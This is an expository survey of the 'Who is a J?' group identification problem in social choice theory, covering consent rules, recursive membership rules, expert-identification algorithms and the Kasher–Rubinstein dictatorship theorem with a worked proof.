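2. Rename the people other than j in any way and leave j's name alone. This shuffles the other people's entries in column j, and by symmetry j's status stays the same. So it depends only on j's own opinion and on the number b of other people who name j.
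3. Now exchange the names of j and some other person k. By symmetry, k's status must depend on k's opinion and k's count in the same way as j's status does on j's. One function therefore covers everybody.
4. By monotonicity, extra votes never hurt. So there is a number c such that a person who claims to belong is in exactly when b ≥ c, and a number d such that a person who denies it is in exactly when b ≥ d. Either number can equal n, which means never, because there are only n − 1 other people. Changing one's own no to a yes cannot hurt either, so c ≤ d. Setting s = c + 1 and t = n − d + 1 gives a consent rule, and c ≤ d becomes s + t ≤ n + 2.
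5. Suppose duality holds as well. Exchanging all 0s and 1s turns a claimant with b votes from others into a denier with n − 1 − b such votes. The claimant is in when b ≥ c, and the denier is out when n − 1 − b < d, or b ≥ n − d. By duality these must be the same cases, so c = n − d, which means s = t.

For five people, this leaves 21 rules, three of which have equal quotas. Two others are constant rules, one that admits everybody (s = 1, t = 6) and one that admits nobody (s = 6, t = 1).

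Samet and Schmeidler's working paper also shows that none of the four axioms follows from the other three. Unanimity violates only duality, a dictatorship violates only symmetry, and the rule that admits exactly the people who deny belonging violates only monotonicity. A rule that lets the people about whom everyone agrees settle the disputed cases violates only independence.

Independence also limits where consent rules can be used. Samet and Schmeidler prove that a rule satisfying independence and symmetry either always admits everybody, always admits nobody, or can produce every possible subset. So no such rule can fill a committee with a fixed number of seats, where a candidate's chances should depend on how the other candidates are judged.

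Self-identification is the only consent rule that satisfies the liberal principle. If everyone names only themselves, the principle requires that somebody get in with a single vote, so s must be 1. The same argument with "in" and "out" swapped gives t = 1.

### Equal and unequal quotas

Duality is reasonable when being in and being out have similar consequences. Samet and Schmeidler's example, as Çengelci reports it, is being a Democrat or a Republican. They suggest s > t for a right that affects other people, such as driving on public roads, because claiming the right should take more support than giving it up. They suggest s < t for a status that imposes an obligation, so that taking on the duty is easier than getting out of it.

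When the quotas are unequal, the result can depend on whether people are asked who is a member or who is not. Suppose three people use s = 2 and t = 1, and only person 1 names person 1. Person 1 lacks a second vote and is not a member. If everyone is instead asked who the non-members are, person 1 denies being one, and with t = 1 that denial is enough, so person 1 is not a non-member either. With s = 1 and t = 2, the same opinions make person 1 both a member and a non-member. Çengelci proves that nobody can be both if and only if s ≥ t, and that nobody can be neither if and only if s ≤ t. A society that chooses unequal quotas therefore has to fix the question in advance. This is easy for a driving licence, where the natural question is who should have one.

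### Where the special weight comes from

None of these axioms refers to people's opinions of themselves, yet most consent rules give those opinions extra weight. Samet and Schmeidler trace this to symmetry, which allows people to exchange names only if they do so both as judges and as candidates. A person's judgement of themselves therefore remains a self-judgement after any exchange, so a rule can treat the diagonal of the table, where people judge themselves, differently from the rest without favouring anyone by name.

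Samet and Schmeidler think that in some cases the link between a person and an issue can't be broken. If Adam changes his name to Barry, Adam's reading a certain book becomes Barry's reading it, and it hardly makes sense to treat my reading as someone else's issue. My apple is different, because it's easy to imagine a society in which it isn't mine. They interpret the philosopher John Locke's argument that people own things because of the work they put into them as an attempt to establish such a link for property. They conclude that the theory need not start from rights, because a right can rest on the more basic assumption that certain links between people and issues are socially meaningful. This assumption leaves open how the link should count, and it could even produce a liability.

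The argument shows how a right over one's own status is possible, but the axioms do not require one. Symmetry allows the diagonal to matter, and monotonicity prevents a person's own opinion from counting against them. When n is odd, majority rule satisfies all four axioms and gives the diagonal no special role. Anyone who wants to exclude a special role can add anonymity or *neutrality*. Neutrality requires that renaming people as candidates, while leaving them alone as judges, only renames the result, so the same supporters must suffice for every candidate. With s = t = 2 and five people, C and D together can admit D, but they cannot admit A if A and the others say no. Samet and Schmeidler note that adding neutrality to their four axioms has the same effect as adding anonymity, which leaves only majority rule, and only when n is odd.

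The disagreement between majority rule and self-identification is therefore about whether, and how much, it should matter that the person judging is also the person being judged. A licensing board that ignores the applicant's own vote and a census that accepts everyone's answer can both use rules that satisfy symmetry, monotonicity and independence and differ only in their quotas.

### Choosing the weight when opinions are evidence

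If membership is a matter of fact, such as whether someone has a certain skill, one can calculate the best weight for each judge. Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to belong or not before anyone votes. Suppose also that judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whether or not the candidate belongs, and that the judges make mistakes independently. Then a yes from judge i multiplies the odds that the candidate belongs by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a no divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the most accurate method is a weighted vote in which judge i's weight is log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), the *log-odds* of being right. This is a standard theorem about juries whose members differ in competence.

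With five people and s = t = 2, a candidate's own vote weighs three times as much as each other vote. If the others are each right 60% of the time, their odds of being right are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose the candidate's log-odds are three times theirs, in line with the weights. The candidate's odds are then 1.5³ = 3.375, so the candidate is right 77.1% of the time. The consent rule gives the right answer in 78.1% of cases and majority rule in 74.2%.

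The gain over believing the candidate is only one percentage point, but choosing a rule doesn't require precise estimates. If the others are right 60% of the time, s = t = 2 is the most accurate rule for any candidate who is right between about 69% and 84% of the time. Above that range the best rule is self-identification, and below it, down to 50%, the best is majority rule. Fioravanti and Tohmé remark that others may often be better judges of a person's traits. Even then, majority rule is best with five people, provided the candidate is right more than half the time. The candidate's vote makes a difference only when the other four are split evenly, and following it is then better than guessing.

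Unequal quotas also make sense on this reading. Suppose that licensing a bad driver is twice as harmful as refusing a good one, and that the judges are as accurate as in the example. The votes in favour must then outweigh those against by log 2, which is about 1.7 times the weight of an ordinary vote. Since the seven points can only split with an odd difference, the candidate needs a lead of three, or five points out of seven. This is the consent rule with s = 3 and t = 1, under which an applicant needs two other people to agree and nobody gets a licence they do not want. The quota s should also be higher than t for a status that people are more likely to claim falsely than to deny falsely, as when the untrained villager claims to be a doctor, because a person's yes about themselves is then weaker evidence than a no.

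The most doubtful assumption is that the judges' mistakes are independent. Four neighbours who have all heard the same rumour about a candidate provide little more evidence than one, so the candidate's own vote should weigh more than the formula suggests. If opinions create membership, the theorem does not help. Choosing the quotas then means weighing a person's claim to decide who they are against the group's claim to decide whom it accepts.

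### Personal quotas and linked issues

Cengelci and Sanver (2010), in *Simple Collective Identity Functions*, place consent rules with equal quotas in a larger class, which they describe using *winning coalitions*. A set of people is a winning coalition for j if j is a member whenever exactly those people name j. Çengelci's thesis shows that every independent rule can be described by listing the winning coalitions for each candidate. Monotonicity means that a winning coalition remains one when more people join it. Duality means that however we divide the society into two groups, exactly one of them is a winning coalition. A rule that satisfies independence, monotonicity and duality is called *simple*. Under the liberal rule, the winning coalitions for j are all those that contain j. Under a dictatorship, they are all those that contain the dictator, whoever the candidate is. Both of these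 rules are simple, and a consent rule is simple exactly when s = t.

With this description, we can split symmetry into two demands. The first is that everyone other than j counts equally as a judge of whether j belongs. The simple rules that meet this demand are consent rules in which each person has their own quota. For instance, three people could have the quotas 1, 1 and 2, so that the first two decide for themselves and a majority decides about the third. A club could use such a rule to let its founders decide their own membership while requiring newcomers to find a supporter. The second demand is that people are treated equally as candidates, and adding it brings back a single quota for everyone.

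Çengelci also derives the liberal rule from a single profile, the one in which everyone names only themselves. A simple rule that admits everybody in this profile must be the liberal rule, because each person j is then a winning coalition for themselves. By monotonicity every coalition that contains j wins for j, and by duality every coalition without j loses. Çengelci considers the condition fairly mild and takes the result as support for self-identification. But this profile is the hardest case for self-identification, since everyone else rejects each person's claim, and accepting all the claims there already means accepting that one's own word is enough.

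*Rights and Consent* (Ju, 2004) and *Individual Powers and Social Consent* (Ju, 2006) generalise the theorem in another direction, to any list of yes-or-no issues, whether or not they concern membership. A person has a power over an issue if the decision follows that person's opinion exactly when enough people share it. One of Ju's examples is the power of the President of the United States to make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree. A *linkage* assigns each issue to a person, for example each piece of property to its owner or each proposal to whoever made it. Ju proves that a rule satisfies monotonicity, independence and a version of symmetry that respects at least one linkage if and only if a system of such powers represents it. Samet and Schmeidler's theorem is the special case in which the only possible linkage connects each person to the question of their own membership.

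Ju's general version helps to assess their claim about rights. It takes the possible linkages between people and issues as given, and only people linked to an issue can have a special power over it. If a possible linkage connects every issue to the same person, that person can hold all the powers. The axioms turn a link into a conditional right, but they do not determine which links a society should recognise.

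Ju also allows neutral opinions, which the table of 0s and 1s excludes. The quotas can then depend on how many people take a side. If a neutral person switches to yes, j must not lose membership as a result, so one more person taking a side can raise a quota by at most one. If a neutral person switches to no, j must not gain membership as a result, so one more person taking a side can never lower a quota. Duality becomes impossible, because if j is neutral about j and the others are evenly divided, exchanging yes and no leaves all the counts unchanged. The decision therefore stays the same, whereas duality requires it to change. The "self-dependent" rules that Ju characterised in 2013 also cover neutral opinions.

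Cho and Moreno-Ternero strengthen Samet and Schmeidler's result by deriving consent rules from symmetry and two new axioms, separability and individual monotonicity. They also extend their result to decisions with more than two possible values, provided there are enough people.

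## Membership granted step by step by those already in

Consent rules count everyone's vote on a candidate, including the votes of people who turn out not to belong. Letting only members decide is circular, as in the Hobbit example. Recursive rules avoid this by working in rounds. They start with people whose membership seems clear and let them admit others, who can then admit more. The process stops when a round adds nobody.

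Kasher's own method works this way. Dimitrov and colleagues analyse it together with a variant that Kasher and Rubinstein had mentioned only in passing.

### Two starting sets

Kasher's *consensus-start rule* begins with the set K₀ of people whom everybody names. Each round adds everyone whom at least one current member names, so Kₜ consists of Kₜ₋₁ and all j with P(i, j) = 1 for some i in Kₜ₋₁. The *liberal-start rule* adds people in the same way but begins with the set L₀ of everyone who claims membership.

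In the five-person example, A names A and B; B names A, B and C; C names A, B and D; D names A and D; and E names A and E.

| Round | Consensus start | Liberal start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {A} | {A, B, D, E} |
| 1 | {A, B} (A names B) | {A, B, C, D, E} (B names C) |
| 2 | {A, B, C} (B names C) | no change, stop |
| 3 | {A, B, C, D} (C names D) | |
| 4 | no change, stop | |

If we draw an arrow from each person to everyone on their list, the group consists of the starting set and everyone reachable from it along the arrows. E stays out under Kasher's rule because only E names E. Anyone in K₀ names themselves and so belongs to L₀, so the consensus-start group is always contained in the liberal-start group.

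Kasher called K₀ the "incontrovertible core" and regarded it as a first approximation. Dimitrov and colleagues explain that he expanded it because each newly accepted member may bring a new view of what it means to belong, and a rule for combining such views must take it into account. Kasher thought of a collective as a family of smaller groups, each with its own tradition and idea of who is a member.

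This is a good reason to listen to new members, but it does not explain why one member's approval should outweigh the objections of all the others. In the dispute over conversion in Israel, for example, Orthodox authorities accept that a Reform rabbi with a Jewish mother is a Jew under Orthodox law, but they reject that rabbi's converts. Under Kasher's rule, accepting the rabbi as a Jew would mean accepting every convert the rabbi names.

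### The axioms behind the two rules

Kasher and Rubinstein left open how to axiomatise Kasher's method. They wrote that the difficulty was to justify starting from the people whom everyone accepts instead of, say, those who claim membership. Dimitrov and colleagues found axioms for both rules.

*Equal treatment of insiders' views* means that it doesn't matter which member supports a candidate. Suppose j stops naming i and k starts naming i, with no other changes. If j was a member before the change and k is a member after it, i's status must stay the same.

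*Irrelevance of an outsider's view* means that if a non-member j adds i to their list, i's status does not change. The axiom needs a different exception for each rule. For the consensus start, it does not apply if j's vote makes support for i unanimous. For the liberal start, it does not apply if j and i are the same person, because people can become members by claiming membership.

The consensus-start rule is the only one that satisfies consensus, equal treatment of insiders' views and the first version of irrelevance. The liberal-start rule is the only one that satisfies consensus, equal treatment, the second version of irrelevance and a strong form of monotonicity, under which adding votes anywhere in the table never removes anyone from the group. The choice of starting set, which had troubled Kasher and Rubinstein, therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can become members by saying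 they belong.

The first half of both proofs shows that a rule satisfying the axioms admits nobody whom the recursive procedure leaves out. It starts from a table without votes, where consensus keeps everyone out, and adds votes one at a time. Suppose the procedure leaves out i although j names i. Then it also leaves out j, since otherwise j would have brought i in. Without j's vote for i, the rule leaves both out by the induction hypothesis. Restoring that vote adds only an outsider's opinion, so the rule still leaves i out.

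The second half shows that the rule admits everyone whom the procedure admits. For the consensus start, it works down from the full table, where everybody names everybody and so consensus admits them all. Consensus also ensures that the rule admits the core. Suppose that i joins later because a member j names i. The argument of Dimitrov and colleagues can then be split into two cases.

- The procedure leaves somebody out, say k. Let i add k to their list. The new table has one more vote, so by the induction hypothesis the rule agrees with the procedure there and admits k. But j does not name k, so support for k is not unanimous, and an outsider's vote could not have brought k in. Therefore i is a member.
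- The procedure admits everybody. Choose someone, k, who does not name i, and add a vote from k for i. By the induction hypothesis, everybody is now in. Then withdraw k's vote again. Since j is a member and still names i, equal treatment of insiders' views keeps i in.

For the liberal start, the crucial step is to show that everyone who claims membership gets it. Suppose i claims it but is out, and let Q be the people who do not name i. If we remove everyone in Q from all lists, i is still out by monotonicity, and everyone in Q is out by consensus. Now suppose the people in Q add i to their lists one by one. They are outsiders, so their votes should change nothing. But in the end everybody names i, so i must be in by consensus, a contradiction. For a person who joins in a later round, we can replace the vote of the member who named them with their own vote for themselves. That vote gets them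 in, so by equal treatment the member's vote must have been enough too.

The first version of the paper, from 2003, needed seven axioms for Kasher's rule. One was *equal treatment of outsiders' views*, which says that the group stays the same if a vote passes from one non-member to another. This axiom helps prove that an empty core leads to an empty group. If everyone names everybody except themselves, the group contains everybody or nobody by symmetry, and a weak liberal axiom rules out everybody because nobody claims to belong. Since everyone is then an outsider, the missing votes can be moved around, so the group is also empty in any other table where each person lacks exactly one vote. By monotonicity it stays empty when more votes are removed. The liberal-start rule violates equal treatment of outsiders' views, because a vote for k that passes from another outsider to k becomes a claim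 of membership.

### Why a person's status depends on opinions about others

Suppose B removes C from their list in the example. Nobody names C any more, so under Kasher's rule C is no longer a member and cannot bring in D. The group shrinks to {A, B}, and D loses membership even though nobody's opinion of D has changed. This violates independence, but not weak independence, since C's status has changed too. The liberal-start rule also violates independence. If A and B both remove B from their lists, the group becomes {A, D, E}, and C loses membership despite having the same single vote as before.

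Samet and Schmeidler consider independence the wrong requirement when only some people's votes count, because opinions about other people determine who the judges are.

This matters for their theorem about Hobbits, in which exclusive self-determination, monotonicity, duality and independence together lead to self-identification. The liberal-start rule satisfies monotonicity, and it satisfies exclusive self-determination because it never uses outsiders' opinions of members. So if independence and duality are not required, Hobbits can have a joint say in who the Hobbits are. Kasher's rule does not satisfy exclusive self-determination. In the example, E is an outsider but can empty the group by no longer naming A, the only person whom everybody names.

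### Empty groups and long chains

An empty core is likely in any large society. Suppose 1,000 people agree almost completely that they all belong, with each of the million entries in the table independently a yes with probability 99%. The chance that everybody names a particular person is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and the chance that everybody names at least one person in common is about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the group has no members under Kasher's rule.

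Once the procedure admits a few people, it tends to admit many more. In a large society where everyone names three other people at random, the share x of people whom a chain eventually reaches satisfies x = 1 − e⁻³ˣ, so x is about 94%. Actual opinions are not random, and a community that nobody outside it names can stay separate, but a single vote from a group member for someone in that community is enough to connect the two. In *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification*, a thesis on how hard it is for outsiders to steer such rules, Junker (2022) likewise notes that both rules often produce either an empty group or a very large one.

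The example shows how little support a person may need to get in. Under Kasher's rule, D gets in through C, although neither A nor B names D. C's vote is decisive, even though C denies being a member and got in only because B named them. The liberal start avoids an empty core as long as somebody claims to belong, but it makes the problem of lenient members worse, since false claimants can admit others too. An untrained villager who claims to be a doctor would be counted as one, and so would anybody the villager names.

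Both rules also treat membership and non-membership differently. If we ask the five people who the non-members are, every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1. Nobody gets five votes as a non-member, so Kasher's rule finds no non-members, although it did not classify E as a member either. The liberal start classified all five as members, but it now also classifies B, C, D and E as non-members. Only C claims to be a non-member, but C names E, and E names B and D.

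Kasher's reason for the expansion might justify some of this difference. Members of a nation may share a tradition that each of them can help to interpret, whereas people outside it need not have anything in common. The argument is weaker for two rival parties or churches, where being outside one may mean belonging to the other.

### Requiring members to agree

Kasher and Rubinstein describe a stricter rule that also starts from the core and violates only weak independence. Newcomers must claim membership and have every current member's support. Junker presents this *iterative consensus rule* as an alternative to the two lenient ones. In the example, A is the core and accepts B, who also claims membership. C denies belonging, and A does not name D or E, so the group is {A, B}.

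Junker points out that the definition leaves two questions open. The first is whether a candidate needs the approval of all current members or only of those who joined in the previous round. If all must approve, nobody can join after the first round, because anyone acceptable to the enlarged group was already acceptable to the core. If only the latest members must approve, the process can continue, but a chain of approvals can again admit someone the core rejects. Suppose A names A and B, B names everybody, and C names A and C. Only A is named by everyone, so A forms the core and admits B. B alone can then admit C, whom A rejects.

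The second question is what to do when the core is empty. The group could be empty too, or one could argue that everyone who claims membership should get in, since there are no core members to object. Junker includes a version with this liberal reading, which gives E a perverse incentive to stop naming A, the one undisputed member. While everybody names A, the group is {A, B}. If E removes A from their list, the core is empty and the group becomes {A, B, D, E}.

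*He said that he said that I am a J* (Houy, 2006) characterises a rule with a different way of making an empty result less likely. The rule selects the people whom everybody designates indirectly, meaning that a chain of votes leads to them from each person in the society. When Kasher's core is not empty, the two rules give the same group. Everyone names the people in the core, so everyone has a chain to whomever the core can reach, and the core has no chain to anyone else. The rules differ when the core is empty. If E names B and E instead of A and E, nobody has all five votes and Kasher's group is empty, but Houy's rule still selects {A, B, C, D}. One person can still make the result empty under Houy's rule by naming nobody. Houy's *I want to be a J!* (2007) belongs to the literature on liberalism in group identification, which Dimitrov and colleagues cite in connection with the liberal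 start.

### When the judges can lose their places

Under all the rules so far, members stay in once admitted. The procedure in Ballester and García-Lapresta's *A recursive group decision making procedure for choosing qualified individuals* instead reassesses everyone in each round, including current members. Everyone judges in the first round, and after that only those who qualified in the previous round judge. Opinions can be any number from 0 to 1, and a threshold determines who qualifies. People's opinions of themselves count only if they are the sole judge.

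Such a procedure may never end. Suppose that in a society of three, person 1 names everyone, persons 2 and 3 name only person 1, and the judges must be unanimous. In the first round, 2 and 3 reject each other, so only person 1 qualifies. Person 1 is then the sole judge and admits everybody. All three then judge again, as in the first round, so the group alternates between {1} and {1, 2, 3} forever.

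Ballester and García-Lapresta prove that the procedure can also cycle when the median opinion decides and there are at least four people. For the case where the average decides, they give the exact condition on the thresholds that rules out cycles. It requires thresholds so low that, when there are several judges, a single full yes from another judge is enough to keep a current member in. In their numerical example with ten people, only one of 30 combinations of method and threshold produces a cycle, but all 30 use the same table of opinions, so this is little evidence about how often cycles occur.

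### Experts who recognise each other

Recursive rules have a different justification when opinions are evidence about who in fact belongs to the group. The weights that suit independent judges depend on each judge's competence, which a society may not know in advance. Sziklai (2015), in *On how to identify experts in a community*, argues that experts are better than laypeople at recognising experts. A majority of laypeople may reject real experts and recommend dilettantes, so members of an expert group should support each other's membership.

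Sziklai's algorithm starts with the whole community and shrinks it in rounds. A person's *top candidates* are the people on their list who have the most votes overall. Each round keeps only those who are a top candidate of someone still in the group, until nothing changes. In the five-person example, everyone's top candidate is A, so the result is {A}.

The final group is *stable*, meaning that each member is a top candidate of some member, possibly themselves, and every member's top candidates belong to the group. Sziklai proves that the algorithm is the only rule that satisfies stability and two further axioms. One requires the rule to select somebody whenever there is a stable set with an eligible member. The other, exhaustiveness, requires that if the people selected become ineligible while their opinions still count, the rule selects nobody new.

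When the algorithm removes someone, any people who nominate them have already been removed, so that person cannot belong to any stable set. Therefore, no rule that meets the axioms selects more people than the algorithm does. If a rule selected fewer, one could make the people it selected ineligible. The existence axiom would then require the rule to select someone from the remainder, which exhaustiveness forbids.

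Sziklai gives up both independence and monotonicity. Suppose that person 1 names 1 and 2, while 2, 3 and 4 each name only 3. Persons 1 and 2 have one vote each, so both are top candidates of person 1, and the algorithm selects {1, 2, 3}. If person 2 also votes for themselves, they have two votes and become person 1's only top candidate. Person 1 then has no nominator and drops out, and so does person 2, whom only person 1 nominated. Person 2 has lost membership by gaining a vote, which violates monotonicity. Person 1 has lost it although no opinion about person 1 changed, which violates independence. Even if stability is worth having, it is hard to see why more support should count against someone's expertise.

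Sziklai tested the algorithm on 88 articles by 57 authors about the nucleolus, a way of dividing the gains from cooperation in game theory, and counted citations as votes. The algorithm selected Michael Maschler and David Schmeidler, who introduced the nucleolus. A variant that deletes the people who drop out and recounts the votes added Elon Kohlberg, Bezalel Peleg and Lloyd Shapley. Three standard measures of importance in a network, including PageRank, also put Maschler and Schmeidler in the top two. But those measures used the same citations, and Sziklai had chosen the 57 authors as acknowledged experts, so the test does not show that the algorithm can separate experts from laypeople.

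A later version has a parameter that determines how exclusive the list is. Sziklai (2021) applies this version to university departments and research groups in *Ranking institutions within a discipline*.

The original algorithm is easy to exploit, as Sziklai acknowledges. Researchers who cite only themselves and lesser-known colleagues are their own top candidates, which guarantees them a place. In the five-person example, E gets in by removing A from their list and naming only themselves. The algorithm selects {A, E}, although nobody else thinks E belongs.

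## The dictatorship theorem for groups that are neither empty nor universal

Kasher's rule often selects nobody, and under both recursive rules a chain of approvals can let in almost everybody. A society may want to rule out these outcomes in advance. A law that reserves a temple or a tax exemption for members fails in its purpose if the group is empty or includes everyone.

The *proper-subset condition* requires each person's list, and the group that the rule selects, to include at least one person and leave out at least one. With three people, a list can be {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}, so there are 6³ = 216 possible profiles instead of 512.

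Kasher and Rubinstein's second theorem states that, under this condition, the only rules that satisfy consensus and full independence are dictatorships, in which one person's list is always the group. They took the theorem from Rubinstein and Fishburn's *Algebraic aggregation theory* (1986), which treats opinions as strings of numbers, such as 0s and 1s, and allows only some strings.

The theorem needs at least three people, a condition missing from Kasher and Rubinstein's statement. With two people, the only admissible lists are {1} and {2}. The rule that selects {1} unless both people name 2 satisfies both axioms, and neither person is a dictator.

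### Reasons for the condition

Kasher and Rubinstein simply assume that the condition holds. Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, defend the assumption. They expect lawmakers to give legal status only to categories they believe apply to somebody. In a democracy, citizens will have had a say in the categories, so they too are unlikely to leave one empty. Maniquet and Mongin are more troubled by the assumption that all citizens classify everyone else, since most political examples involve only self-designation.

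Their other example is a panel of astronomers who sort distant objects into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and the rest. If there are enough objects, no astronomer will leave a category empty. Here the condition holds as a matter of fact, whatever anyone thinks a good rule should do.

The condition is hardest to deny in *Which worlds are possible?* (List 2006), where a committee judges which of several states of the world are possible. A member who judges none of them possible contradicts themselves, and one who judges all of them possible says nothing informative. List notes that the mathematics is the same as in group identification.

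The case is weaker when people agree that there are members only because each has a particular person in mind. Suppose person 1 names only 2, person 2 names only 3, and person 3 names only 1. Each believes that somebody belongs, but only because of a candidate whom the other two reject. A society that rejects all three candidates has rejected every reason anyone gave for thinking that the group has a member. The case is not weakened in this way if people have a separate reason to think so, for instance because they know that somebody has been looking after the temple.

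Independence is harder to defend when membership is a matter of fact. Suppose a society knows that at least one of three people belongs and learns that 1 and 2 do not. Then 3 must belong, whatever anyone thinks of 3. Evidence against some candidates is therefore evidence for the others, but independence does not let the rule use it.

### How familiar rules fail

As the first section showed, majority rule admits everybody when the three lists are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The liberal rule fails in the profile just described. Each person names only the next one, so nobody claims to belong and the rule admits nobody.

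Among the 216 profiles for three people, majority rule produces an empty or universal group in 12 and the liberal rule in 54. If all admissible lists are equally likely, the liberal rule's probability of doing so halves with each additional person and is about 0.2% for ten people. But the theorem covers only rules that give an admissible answer in every profile.

No other consent rule qualifies either. A rule with s above 1 selects nobody when everyone names only themselves, and a rule with t above 1 selects everybody when everyone names all the others but not themselves. The only remaining consent rule is the liberal rule, which fails as shown above.

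List gives a similar argument for rules with a single quota q, letting the number of judges, n, differ from the number of candidates, k. Since each judge names at least one candidate, some candidate must get at least n/k votes. The group is therefore certain to have a member exactly when q < n/k + 1. Each judge also leaves out at least one candidate, so the group is certain to leave somebody out exactly when q > n(k − 1)/k. With 100 judges and three candidates, the quota would have to be at most 34 and at least 67, so no quota works. With 101 judges and two candidates, both limits are 51, so majority rule works. List's version of the theorem requires at least three candidates and at least two judges, and nobody needs to be both a judge and a candidate.

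When everyone names only themselves, everyone's position is the same, so a symmetric rule, which treats people alike, must include all of them in the group or none. The proper-subset condition forbids both, so no symmetric rule can satisfy it, even without consensus or independence.

Kasher and Rubinstein give an example that avoids this problem by favouring some people by name. Their rule selects the people with the most votes, and if all candidates tie, it selects a fixed proper subset of the society. It satisfies consensus because a person whom everybody names is always among those with the most votes, and a person whom nobody names never is, since the lists are not empty. But like the similar rule in the first section, it violates independence.

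Conversely, a rule that always selects the same proper subset satisfies independence but violates consensus. Together, the two examples show that neither axiom implies the other. By the theorem, even a rule that may favour people by name can satisfy both axioms only if one judge alone decides who belongs to the group.

### What happens without the condition

If empty and universal groups are allowed, majority rule and the liberal rule both satisfy consensus and independence, as the table in the first section showed. Maniquet and Mongin point out that the impossibility depends on excluding these groups, although Kasher and Rubinstein did not emphasise this condition. Summaries often leave it out. For example, the abstract of Saporiti (2011), *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, says that any method of aggregating opinions about membership must be dictatorial or violate one of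 the two axioms. This is false without the condition, which Saporiti does state in the paper itself.

With three people, there are eight ways to fill in a column of the table. Consensus fixes the outcome for two of them, and a rule that satisfies both axioms can give either outcome for each of the other six. This gives 2⁶ = 64 ways of deciding about each candidate and 64³ = 262,144 rules. Only three of these rules, the dictatorships, always select some but not all of the people when people's lists meet the condition.

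The theorem depends on the restriction on the resulting group. If every list must be a proper subset but the group need not be, all 262,144 rules remain available. The theorem also needs both parts of the restriction. The inclusive rule satisfies both axioms if the group only has to be non-empty, and unanimity satisfies them if the group only has to leave somebody out.

### The proof

Saporiti replaces Rubinstein and Fishburn's algebraic proof with a direct one, modelled on a textbook proof of Arrow's theorem, and writes it out for three people. In his example, countries judge which of them are democracies.

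The proof is about coalitions that prevail when everyone else disagrees with them. Saporiti calls a coalition L *semi-decisive* for a candidate if the candidate is in whenever exactly the people in L name them, and out whenever exactly the people outside L name them. A decisive coalition is stronger, because its view prevails whatever the others think. Saporiti uses eight lemmas, which we can condense into five steps.

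1. Let person 1 name only 2, person 2 only 1, and person 3 only themselves, so that each candidate has one vote. Suppose the group were {1, 2}. Everyone could then add 3 to their list. By independence 1 and 2 would stay in, and by consensus 3 would be in as well, so the group would include everybody. The same argument excludes the other pairs. The group therefore has exactly one member, who got in with a single vote. Say this is person 2, whom only person 1 names.

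2. Take any coalition L. Let the people in L name j and the people outside L name k, and call the third candidate m. If everybody also names m, then m is in, so j and k cannot both be in. If nobody names m, then m is out, so j and k cannot both be out. By independence, j and k each have the same status in the two cases, so exactly one of them is in.

3. Suppose L's votes alone get j in. By step 2, the votes of those outside L do not get k in. Applying step 2 to k and m, we find that L's votes get m in. If we keep going round the three candidates, it turns out that L's votes get anybody in and the votes of those outside L get nobody in. So L is semi-decisive for everyone. If L's votes do not get j in, the same argument shows that the people outside L are semi-decisive for everyone. For each coalition, then, either it or its complement is semi-decisive, but not both. Since person 1's vote got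 person 2 in, {1} is semi-decisive.

4. If two coalitions are semi-decisive, so is their overlap. Take {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and let the three lists be {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Candidate 1 has the votes of 1 and 2, and candidate 2 has the votes of 1 and 3, so both are in. Candidate 3 must then be out, despite having the votes of 2 and 3. So {2, 3} is not semi-decisive, and by step 3 its complement {1} is. In general, one coalition names the first candidate, the other names the second, and everyone outside the overlap names the third. The overlap cannot be empty, because everybody would then name the third candidate and all three would be in.

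5. If {1, 2} were not semi-decisive, {3} would be. But {3} does not overlap with {1}, so this is impossible. The same goes for {1, 3}. Every coalition that contains person 1 therefore gets its candidate in, and no coalition without person 1 does. Person 1 is a dictator.

Step 4 uses the profile on which majority rule failed. Under majority rule, all three pairs are semi-decisive, but the profile shows that at most two can be.

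With more people, steps 2 to 5 work in the same way if everybody names the additional candidates (or, in the second case of step 2, if nobody does). Saporiti finds the dictator by shrinking a coalition. By consensus, the whole society is semi-decisive. Let L be any semi-decisive coalition with at least two people, and let h be one of them. Either {h} is semi-decisive or everybody except h is. In the latter case, L without h is also semi-decisive, because it is the overlap of L with everybody except h. Either way there is a smaller semi-decisive coalition, and in a finite society this continues until one person is left.

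If everyone is both a judge and a candidate, there is a shorter way to find that person. When everyone names only themselves, the group cannot be empty, so somebody gets in with only their own vote. By step 3, that person is semi-decisive for everyone. Shrinking is needed only for List's more general version, which allows more judges than candidates.

The dictatorship theorem still holds in a society with infinitely many people, for example because new people keep arriving, as long as all the judges are also candidates. This is because the shortcut and steps 2 to 5 do not require a finite society. Fioravanti and Tohmé, in *Asking infinite voters 'Who is a J?'*, leave this case for further research, and expect something like Peter Fishburn's 1970 result that Arrow's theorem fails when there are infinitely many voters. Fishburn's result carries over only if infinitely many judges decide about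 a fixed, finite number of candidates.

### How much consensus contributes

The published version of Saporiti's proof, Saporiti (2012), strengthens the theorem slightly by weakening consensus. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, drops the axiom altogether, building on a result by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel, and determines every rule that remains. Filmus also formalised his main results in the proof checker Lean. With three or more candidates, a rule that satisfies independence and the proper-subset condition must be of one of these kinds:

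- a dictatorship
- a reversed dictatorship, which selects exactly the people whom one fixed person leaves out
- a rule that always admits one particular candidate and always rejects another, and can treat the rest in any way that respects independence.

Rules of the last kind meet the condition trivially, because one person is always in the group and another is always out, whatever opinions people give. With three people there are 1,530 such rules, along with three dictatorships and three reversed dictatorships.

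Consensus excludes every rule except the dictatorships, but a much weaker axiom would exclude most of the others. The non-degeneracy axiom from the literature on self-determination requires only that each person be in the group under some profile and out of it under another. Together with independence and the condition on the result, it leaves only the six dictatorships and reversed dictatorships. Consensus is then needed only to ensure that society follows the dictator instead of doing the opposite.

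### The match with Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine people's rankings of alternatives, such as candidates for an office, into one social ranking. The version without ties has two conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, society must too, and society's ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more alternatives, only dictatorships meet both conditions.

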